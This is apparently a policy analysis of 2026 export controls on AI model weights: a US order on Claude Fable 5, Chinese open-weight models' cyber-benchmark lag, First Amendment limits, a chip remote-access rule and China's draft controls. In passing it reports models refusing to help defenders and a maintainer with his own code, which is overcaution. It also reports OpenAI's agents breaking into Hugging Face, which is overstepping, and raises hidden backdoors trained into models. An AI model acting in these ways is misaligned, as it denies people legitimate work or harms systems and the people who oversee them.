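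The June order responded to a tester's finding, but Anthropic could not have predicted the order from any published standard. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could describe the capabilities of concern in a temporary classification, ECCN 0Y521, so that all developers would know which models need a license. BIS would then have to choose a technical measure, and compute thresholds and capability tests both have difficulties.

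Because Anthropic controlled access to the model, it was able to fix the reported problem by adding a classifier on its own servers, without altering the weights. The June order was therefore a way to press a provider to supervise its users more closely. This works only while the provider has the sole copy of the weights.

The order probably did little to limit attackers. Attackers lost access to a model with strict cyber safeguards for less than three weeks, and they still had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Defenders who had been using Mythos 5 lost a more capable tool, and those outside the approved group waited longer to get it back.

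### Effects abroad

The clearest effect was that customers around the world lost Fable 5 overnight because of a dispute between an American company and its government. Axios reported that the shutdown set back the cyber capabilities of US allies, but did not quantify the setback.

Foreign suppliers quickly promoted alternatives, which Graylin and Rosenwasser say were responses to US policy. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government followed with an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

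The order clearly influenced the advertising, at least in Sakana's case. Z.AI and Rio must have been working on their models before June 12, because no one can train a competitive model in a day. The order can have affected only when they released the models and how they presented them.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also claim that the order caused a loss of trust that will be hard to repair. This is plausible, because a business that has built its products on a model has good reason to want a supplier no foreign government can shut off. But they support the claim mostly with trends that began before the order. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the service's top models in 2026. Low prices probably explain much of that growth. Better evidence would be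 the number of foreign customers who left American providers after June 12 and did not return once Fable 5 was available again.

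## July 2026: Kimi K3 and the foreign availability of open weights

On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on general tests. Four weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had lifted its order restricting foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kimi K3 made foreign availability a practical problem, because a US license requirement achieves little against people who can download a comparable model from China.

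### The models and their licenses

Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi K3 lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any token. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, gives the file size as 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Someone with a gigabit connection can download it in three and a half hours.

Leaving aside reinforcement learning, K3 was probably below the AI diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations. By the standard estimate, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of text to reach that threshold, ten times as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

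K3's license restricts large companies more than attackers, since an intelligence service that runs its own copy in secret has little reason to care about the terms. Willison reports that a business selling access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The license for Kimi K2 a year earlier had only required the largest commercial users to display the model's name. Seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out.

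Z.AI had already published GLM-5.2 on June 16 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), it cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Z.AI announced the successor, GLM-5.3, on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, and Z.AI acknowledged that it would lose control over modifications once the weights were public.

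The weights appeared on August 28. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the license as close to MIT, except that hosting companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must first pass a security review by Z.AI. It also notes that outsiders cannot judge what the two-week delay achieved.

GLM-5.3 is important for weight controls because Z.AI made it only by further training GLM-5.2's 753-billion-parameter base model. In Z.AI's own tests, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78 percent, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, slightly ahead of the best American models.

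OpenAI had gained almost nothing when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking in 2025. Z.AI started from GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, and more than doubled an exploit score within two months. The result suggests that tests of GLM-5.2 as released substantially understated how capable a skilled group could make it. Few attackers have Z.AI's training methods, but a foreign intelligence service might be able to develop something similar.

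Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24 and published its weights on November 4. Maier writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the model was trained from the same base as K3, with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber ability before release (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

The reduction seems to have had limited effect on whole attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than its earlier ones. They performed about equally, although neither completed AISI's hardest range. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that K3.1 Pro refused no tasks and that a successful run cost about $42. AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the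 comparison. The reduction may have worked only on exploit writing, where Moonshot had concentrated its efforts. Attacking a network also requires other skills, such as stealing credentials and moving between machines.

American companies publish weights too. Amazon released Ergo on December 1, and it became the leading US open-weight model, though it trailed K3.1 Pro.

### How many months open models trail

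Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that performs as well as a new open one and counting the time between the two releases. The result depends on which tests and closed models they use and on the date they count to.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on a general index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 days for K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Ergo. These figures can understate the real lag, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own general index for the first five months of 2026.

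For cyber ability, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technical novice to expert. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on these tasks, but on the simulated corporate network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the network comparison because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that the model often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one.

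*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, gives a larger figure for the lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They counted to October, when they were writing. Counting to the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, gives a lag of roughly four to five months, which agrees with AISI. Epoch cautions that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

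| Measurement | Open model | General lag | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | 4 months on average | Not measured |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Not measured | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on a simulated network |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Not measured | 6 to 7 months, counted to October |
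| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months | Not measured |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not measured | About 5 months |

The last cyber figure is the 148 days between the release of Mythos 5 on June 9 and the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. AISI says only that the gap has broadly held since July.

The strongest open models probably lag further behind the frontier in cyber ability than in general ability. K3.1 Pro was about two months behind in general ability but five months behind on AISI's networks. K3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, close to Claude Opus 5's 63, but it scored only 32 percent on ExploitBench, where the leading US models averaged 76 percent. GLM-5.2 is an exception, since CAISI found it closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

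Much of this variation may come from what each developer chose to train its models to do. Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and its scores rose for exploiting flaws as well as for finding them. A company can therefore shorten the cyber lag without a new base model or a larger training run, so the most recent lag is not a reliable forecast for the next model.

### What foreign availability meant for a US control

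Downloadable Chinese weights easily pass BIS's foreign availability tests on source, access and quantity, so only the quality test is in dispute. In July, a US company could have argued that K3 was comparable to American models from April in general ability, but not to Mythos 5 in writing exploits. By December, AISI's results supported a claim of comparability with Mythos 5 in attacking simulated networks. The same claim could not be made about the newest closed models, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index, well above GLM-5.3.

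The AI diffusion rule's threshold started at 10^26 operations and was supposed to rise with the best open model, but K3's release would not have raised it if K3 took fewer operations than that to train. In that case, a US company that had used 2 × 10^26 operations to reach the same ability would still have needed a license to export its closed model's weights, although its foreign customers could download K3.

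### The time a control can gain

Suppose that an open model equal to a closed one appears *L* months after it. Without a control, an attacker would have needed *S* months to get the closed weights by buying, licensing or stealing them. A control that works perfectly then delays the attacker by:

time gained = L − S, or zero if S is greater than L

A control can delay an attacker by at most *L*, and it achieves the full *L* only if the attacker could otherwise have had the weights on the first day. This limit applies to attackers who are willing and able to use the open model. With a cyber lag of five months, a perfect control on the weights of Mythos 5 could have delayed these attackers until early November at the latest. In practice, *S* was probably long because Anthropic had no plans to hand the weights to a foreign military, so a license requirement would have added little delay unless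 it also made theft harder.

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have equally good ones without safeguards. The length of that window matters because repairs are slow. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to produce a fix and then waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install it. These are deadlines, and actual repair times vary widely, but they are a useful yardstick:

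| Cyber lag | Days left for finding flaws after 90 days to fix them and 30 to install |
|---|---|
| 4 months | About 0 |
| 5 months | About 30 |
| 7 months | About 90 |

A few months can therefore be enough to fix a browser that updates itself, if defenders start at once and know where to look. They are much less likely to be enough for hospital equipment or industrial controls, which owners may be unable to shut down for an update. By the same standard, the two weeks Z.AI gave its security partners were long enough to find flaws but too short for most manufacturers to fix them.

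The delay also matters more when models improve quickly. At the pace AISI estimated in February, an attacker limited to five-month-old models can complete hacking tasks about half as long as those frontier models can handle. Each new closed model brings a new delay, so a control that held would keep these attackers permanently behind, though their ability would still grow.

AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its estimated lag of four to seven months whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. That lag would put an open equivalent between August and November. K3.1 Pro arrived at the end of that period and matched a later version of Mythos. This is only one case, but it weakens the hope that open developers would take much longer to reproduce the largest advances in hacking.

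### Closed releases, chips and adoption

Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro 11 days after announcing each model, and Z.AI published those of GLM-5.3 after two weeks. Both companies tightened their licenses in 2026, which suggests that giving models away was losing them business, and both treated hacking ability as a reason for caution. Nothing in this record suggests a lasting retreat from open weights, and Amazon's release means that China is not the only source. Chinese companies might still decide to keep their best models closed, in which case *L* would have no fixed end and a US control could achieve much more.

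Running the models is a more immediate obstacle. K3's file would fill 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running it takes additional working memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 data center chips. Smaller versions need less memory. KIberblick lists files for GLM-5.3 ranging from 1,508 gigabytes down to 217, with a marked loss of quality at the smallest sizes, and says a 467-gigabyte version would barely fit on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000.

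Such a computer would be slow. At an assumed 20 tokens per second, generating 10 million tokens would take almost six days, and AISI's longest tests allow 100 million tokens per attempt, counting both input and output. An attacker who wants speed can rent chips or buy access from a company that hosts K3, although the host could notice the abuse. A state can use its own data centers. Scarce chips therefore limit how many attacks a group can run at once more than whether it can run one at all. This suggests that chip controls and weight controls work better together, as BIS intended in 2025.

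KIberblick makes a different argument against alarm, that anyone who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could also have paid $20 for access to a closed model. This is true of the price, but a closed model's provider can refuse the request or close the account. Open weights remove that control, which helps defenders as well as attackers. The same article describes a commercial model refusing to help a software maintainer analyze a flaw in the maintainer's own code. Axios reports that in July Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because safeguards had stopped US frontier models from helping.

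Widespread use of Chinese models is poor evidence of how dangerous they are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. They also judge that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the programming tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its growth. These figures show that businesses find the models good enough and cheap, and that a US control would not deprive foreign customers of a usable product. But a popular model may be bad at hacking, and a skilled group could do great damage with a single copy without appearing in any token count.

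Reports of actual attacks would be better evidence, but there are few. Researchers at the security company Dream found in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so even this case does not establish that the attacker used an open-weight model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that month that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with those models, but AISI's later findings on K3.1 Pro make his warning harder to dismiss.

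### The distillation charge

In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that he also alleged Moonshot had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which are under US export control. Moonshot denied distilling Fable.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and Moonshot introduced K3 37 days later, on July 16. The Commerce Department's order made Fable unavailable for about half of that time. Moonshot could not have trained a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch on Fable's answers in the remaining 18 or so days, so the charge in its strongest form is unlikely to be true.

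Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to fine-tune K3 at the end of training. Training K3 on one billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, which 1,000 advanced chips can finish in less than half an hour. Collecting that many good answers without Anthropic noticing would have been harder. The timing therefore rules out Fable as the source of most of K3's ability, but Fable could still have improved the final version. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, which were available for longer.

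K3's uneven scores, which The Decoder cites in support of the charge, are weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would pick up programming and general knowledge but little about exploits. K3 fits that description, but a model whose developer had not trained it to write exploits would fit it too. GLM-5.2 was also weak at exploits, and Z.AI more than doubled its score with further training. Anthropic's records of who collected answers in bulk would be much stronger evidence, if they could be tied to Moonshot.

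If the charge were true, it would show a gap in any control limited to weights, because the capability would have crossed the border through ordinary answers. To close the gap, a government would have to make providers detect bulk collection of answers or control API access. In June, controlling access had meant cutting off every other customer as well.

Preventing distillation would lengthen *L* only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on distillation. It would probably affect general ability more than hacking, because providers already block the most dangerous answers and Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws through practice. But a rival with a weaker general model would also have a weaker starting point for training a model to hack.

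## August to November 2026: US options once weights are published

A developer cannot recall weights it has published. Hugging Face could delete Kimi K3's page if a US court ordered it to, but people who had already downloaded the file would still have it and could post it on sites outside US jurisdiction. Export controls also stop applying at that point, because the exclusion for published material covers most files that anyone can download. Officials can therefore only act before a developer publishes, or act on the companies, computers and users that a published model depends on.

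### Four measures and what each would stop

The most direct measure would require US developers to get a license before publishing the weights of a dangerous model. BIS would have to narrow the exclusion for published material, as it already does for encryption software and firearm files. No such requirement is in force. ECCN 4E091 exempted published models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the United States opposed export controls on open weights.

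A license requirement could keep a US company from giving a new hacking capability to everyone at once. It would not bind foreign developers, who had the strongest open models in December 2026. Amazon's Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro, so blocking Ergo's release would probably have denied attackers very little. The requirement would matter much more if a US company wanted to publish a model nearly as capable as the best closed models.

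An analysis in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would defeat the purpose of open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. It favors judging models one at a time. The objection is strong against a rule about who may download a model, but weaker against a licensing rule that only allows or refuses publication, since that requires no identity checks.

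A second measure is to put foreign laboratories on the Entity List, BIS's list of organizations that need a license to receive US items. BIS added Z.AI in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu, but the company still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 later. A listing makes it harder for a laboratory to buy US chips and software, but it does not forbid Americans to download what the laboratory publishes.

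Officials would need a different power to keep Americans from using the models. The Commerce Department can ban transactions in technology from foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. But the emergency powers law behind this authority exempts informational materials, and judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. It is unsettled whether model weights would qualify as informational materials.

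Congress could also make US companies that host foreign models liable when customers use those models in attacks. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that each rule should target whoever controls a particular decision, and points out that in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. A hosting company is in a similar position because it can see requests and close accounts. Liability would give it a reason to watch for attacks, but would not affect a group that runs the model on its own chips or uses a foreign host. No such general federal rule seems to exist, although a victim could try an ordinary negligence claim.

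Bans on government use are the easiest of the four to adopt. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025, and members of Congress proposed a similar ban for federal devices. These measures mainly addressed the risk of user data reaching China, which largely disappears when an agency runs the weights on its own computers. A developer could still have trained hidden behavior into a model, such as writing insecure code in certain circumstances. A ban therefore makes sense for sensitive systems, but it does not stop attackers from using the model.

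### The industry letter

On July 24, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, more than 200 companies and organizations opposed broad restrictions in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks signed it, but Anthropic did not.

The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that open models let many teams look for flaws at the same time. They also warn that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

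Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Google and OpenAI also sell closed models that compete with open ones, which makes their support somewhat more persuasive. The point about defenders has good evidence, since Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers can fix it and users can install the fix, but if a model turns out to be dangerously good at hacking, an attacker can keep using the original copy. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but once someone has demonstrated the harm, it is too late to withhold the weights. The letter is more convincing as an argument against a general ban than against testing the few most capable models before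 release.

Others would rather compete or wait than restrict. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes making safer open-weight models a national priority so that China does not dominate the field. This could win over legitimate users, but an attacker would still choose whichever model was most useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run but sees no need to put political effort into banning them now, partly because closed models are about six months ahead, which can give warning. That argument is reasonable if software makers use the time to fix flaws, though for cyber capability the lead was closer to five months by December.

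### The review of new frontier models

After the Fable 5 dispute, the administration set up a review of new frontier models. Reportedly, the review is voluntary and exempts open-weight models. The government has not published its terms.

If so, the exemption fits the administration's support for open models and avoids a legal fight over the right to publish. Foreign developers would also have little reason to take part. But a review before release is more valuable for an open model than a closed one, because an open model's developer cannot add safeguards later the way Anthropic did with Fable 5.

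Governments can test an open model before its weights are public. The British and American institutes did this with Kimi K3, publishing their assessment after Moonshot announced the model but before it released the weights. They had no power to delay the release.

Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell what test result would lead officials to ask for a delay. A developer that refused would be taking a risk, since the Commerce Department had shown in June that it was willing to send an is-informed letter. The review may therefore not be fully voluntary for companies with closed models.

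### Whether weights are speech

Under US law, a requirement to get official permission before publishing is a prior restraint, and courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech. If model weights count as speech, the First Amendment could block a licensing system for publishing them, even one that Congress approved.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government treated putting it online as an export that needed a license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application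 referred to the President could wait indefinitely, and applicants had no meaningful way to challenge a refusal in court.

The panel did not decide whether object code is also speech. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its encryption rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. BIS allowed him to export a printed chapter containing the code but required a license for the electronic version. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech even though it also makes a machine do something. But it said that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve a substantial interest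 unrelated to suppressing ideas and to burden no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the license requirement passed this test.

One essay in Lawfare argues that language models deserve even stronger protection than this, because they have a clear claim to be pure speech given how developers make them and what they consist of. If so, a restriction would face strict scrutiny, which very few laws survive.

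Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, takes the opposite view, arguing that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

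Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that "messages from one person to another" is a poor description of a model's answers. For example, ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagreed. The essay does not claim that weights have no First Amendment protection.

The functional view seems stronger. A programmer can read encryption source code and learn how the method works, but nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers. In this respect weights are closer to object code, whose status *Bernstein* left undecided. Still, researchers study weights and share modified versions to communicate their findings, so a court that followed *Junger* might give weights some protection.

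Under intermediate scrutiny, the case could depend on foreign availability. The Supreme Court said in *Turner Broadcasting* (1994) that the government must show that a restriction will directly and materially relieve a real harm. That would be hard to show for a US model weaker than K3.1 Pro, which attackers can already download. The government would have a stronger case for restricting publication of a model far ahead of every open one.

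In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections either way. One possible source for these protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court set conditions for licensing films. The censor had to decide quickly, and to stop a film, had to go to court and prove it was unprotected. A similar system for weights could include a published capability test, a deadline of a few weeks for the decision, and a right to publish unless the government persuaded a judge otherwise.

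Under this approach, officials would have to explain their concerns to a judge, sometimes using classified evidence, and a short deadline could end testing early. But the approach would protect the system against a constitutional challenge and give developers the published standard they lacked in June.

A ban on downloading Chinese models would raise a slightly different problem. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from foreigners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. If weights count as speech, Americans who want to download K3 could rely on that case.

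### Which points of control still work

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls, argues that the controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that users of a technology need and few suppliers provide. Model weights are no longer a chokepoint once they are published.

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. According to another analysis in Just Security, controls still impose costs and delays in areas such as chipmaking equipment, but are unlikely to succeed where innovation spreads through open-weight releases and communities that fine-tune models.

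Advanced chips are a good chokepoint because few companies make them, nobody can copy them over the internet, and restricting them does not raise the same free-speech problem. Laboratories need many of them to train the next model, and people who hold published weights need at least some to run the current one.

### The November 2026 rule on chips and remote computing

Before November, a Chinese company that could not import advanced Nvidia chips could legally rent them in another country. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping these rentals after Kimi K3 drew attention to them. A new rule on the rentals took effect on November 19. BIS published the rule but says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

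The rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS will review applications case by case. The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered, so the owner of a data center in Japan may need a license to rent them to a Chinese company later.

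Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. Roughly:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. The count covers a single data center or several linked ones that share work as one system. The rule has no minimum level of US content, so providers cannot avoid it by building only a small share of US chips into a foreign-made system.

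The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use to suggest products or posts. A data center that was already serving covered customers above the threshold has until February 17, 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue.

To curb smuggling, the rule also now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes these as monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export rules, and BIS could put the people and companies involved on the Entity List.

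Suppose a company in Japan wants to import H100s for one of the following uses:

| Use of the chips | License needed under the remote computing control? |
|---|---|
| Renting 5,000 to Moonshot to train a model | Yes |
| Renting 5,000 to Moonshot to run K3 for its customers | Yes |
| Renting 500 to Moonshot, with no linked data centers | No |
| Renting 5,000 to a Chinese shop for product recommendations | No |
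| Running K3 itself for Japanese customers | Probably not |

The control probably does not cover the last use because the chips would serve Japanese customers, not a Chinese company. This could be less clear if the Japanese company paid Moonshot for the right to host K3, since the rule also covers computing power provided "for" a covered company.

This control also seems not to cover data centers inside the United States, because a supplier that installs chips there is not exporting them. The Remote Access Security Act could address that case, and it was among the bills that Nanos, Patel and Sherman still expected to see more of in December (*No Red Flags*, 2026).

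### Whether the rule limits training or running

The rule covers both training and running models, because the license requirement depends on the amount of computing power, regardless of how the customer uses it. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to a level of computing power usable for "training or running" advanced models. In practice, the threshold is a much greater obstacle to training than to running them.

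Training a new model the size of K3, with 104 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. If each H100 completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 760 of them would need almost two years. Finishing in 90 days would take about 6,000, roughly eight times the threshold. A company could try to rent smaller groups of chips from several unconnected providers, but chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, and linking the sites closely enough to do this could bring them back under the rule.

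Running a finished model below the threshold is much easier than training one. The memory of 760 H100s could hold up to 38 copies of K3's weights, before allowing for working memory. Even at a tenth of the efficiency assumed for training, the chips could process 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for one simulated network attack, in about 11 minutes. Separate attempts do not need to exchange data, so an attacker could also spread them across unconnected data centers. A group outside the covered countries would not trigger the remote computing control unless it was working for a covered company.

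The rule also does not prevent further training, because ordinary fine-tuning takes little computing power. Reinforcement learning takes more because the model must generate many attempts, but a small rented cluster might be enough to specialize a published model for hacking.

The first effects went beyond what the rule required. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that chip sellers had told specialized AI cloud companies they would not supply chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule allows rentals below the threshold, so the sellers were apparently acting out of caution. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes work by the research firm of that name, puts the value of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule at $12.58 billion.

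Chinese developers still have chips at home. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts, that is around a million chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also eased direct sales of certain chips to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The November rule can therefore slow Chinese training and make it more expensive, but it probably cannot stop it.

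According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models in China and run them abroad. Running them abroad on a large scale would also require a license if the laboratory rented the chips itself. Laboratories can avoid this requirement by publishing the weights, because foreign companies can then run the model for their own customers. The rule may give Chinese developers another reason to keep publishing weights.

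## October 2026: China's draft export controls on weights and AI cyber tools

Chinese companies published the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so Chinese export law, unlike US law, could stop those weights before they became public. On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed restricting exports of the largest models and banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious code. Under the proposal, developers could still publish their weights fairly easily.

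### From promoting open release to discussing limits

According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), China's government began supporting open weights largely because the country was short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. When a Chinese company publishes a model, developers around the world improve it, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to it. Government agencies and banks can run the model offline on sensitive data without depending on a foreign provider. Open models also bring China influence abroad. In July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that offers developing countries access to models.

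President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that month that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi turned next to security and control, and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them with openness.

Chinese legal scholars were already suggesting how to do so. At a roundtable held by a court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to bar publication of any model whose parameters could help someone find system vulnerabilities, which, taken literally, would cover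 almost every model that programs well.

A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have the computing power to threaten China with them and the United States already has stronger models. The engineer underrates the threat of cyberattacks. In AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successful attack on a simulated network cost only about $42.

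By early July, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Cheung and Wang cite. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. The three companies had different interests, since Z.AI published its main models, ByteDance kept its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba published most of its Qwen family but held back one of the best. Later that month, Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

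### A draft list and a registration duty

Announcement No. 48, the October measure from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), proposes additions to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. In the meantime, it requires companies to register certain exports.

The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The public could comment until November 15.

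The registration duty took effect on October 16 and lasts until a revised catalogue comes into force. An exporter of any technology on the draft list must first register on the ministry's website if it is doing one of the following:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
- licensing technology held in China for use abroad
- letting a foreign entity become the owner or actual controller of technology held in China
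- making any other kind of export for which the ministry has specifically demanded registration

The company has to name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. The duty also covers exports already under way. In CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026), the ministry says exporters must judge for themselves whether the duty applies to them.

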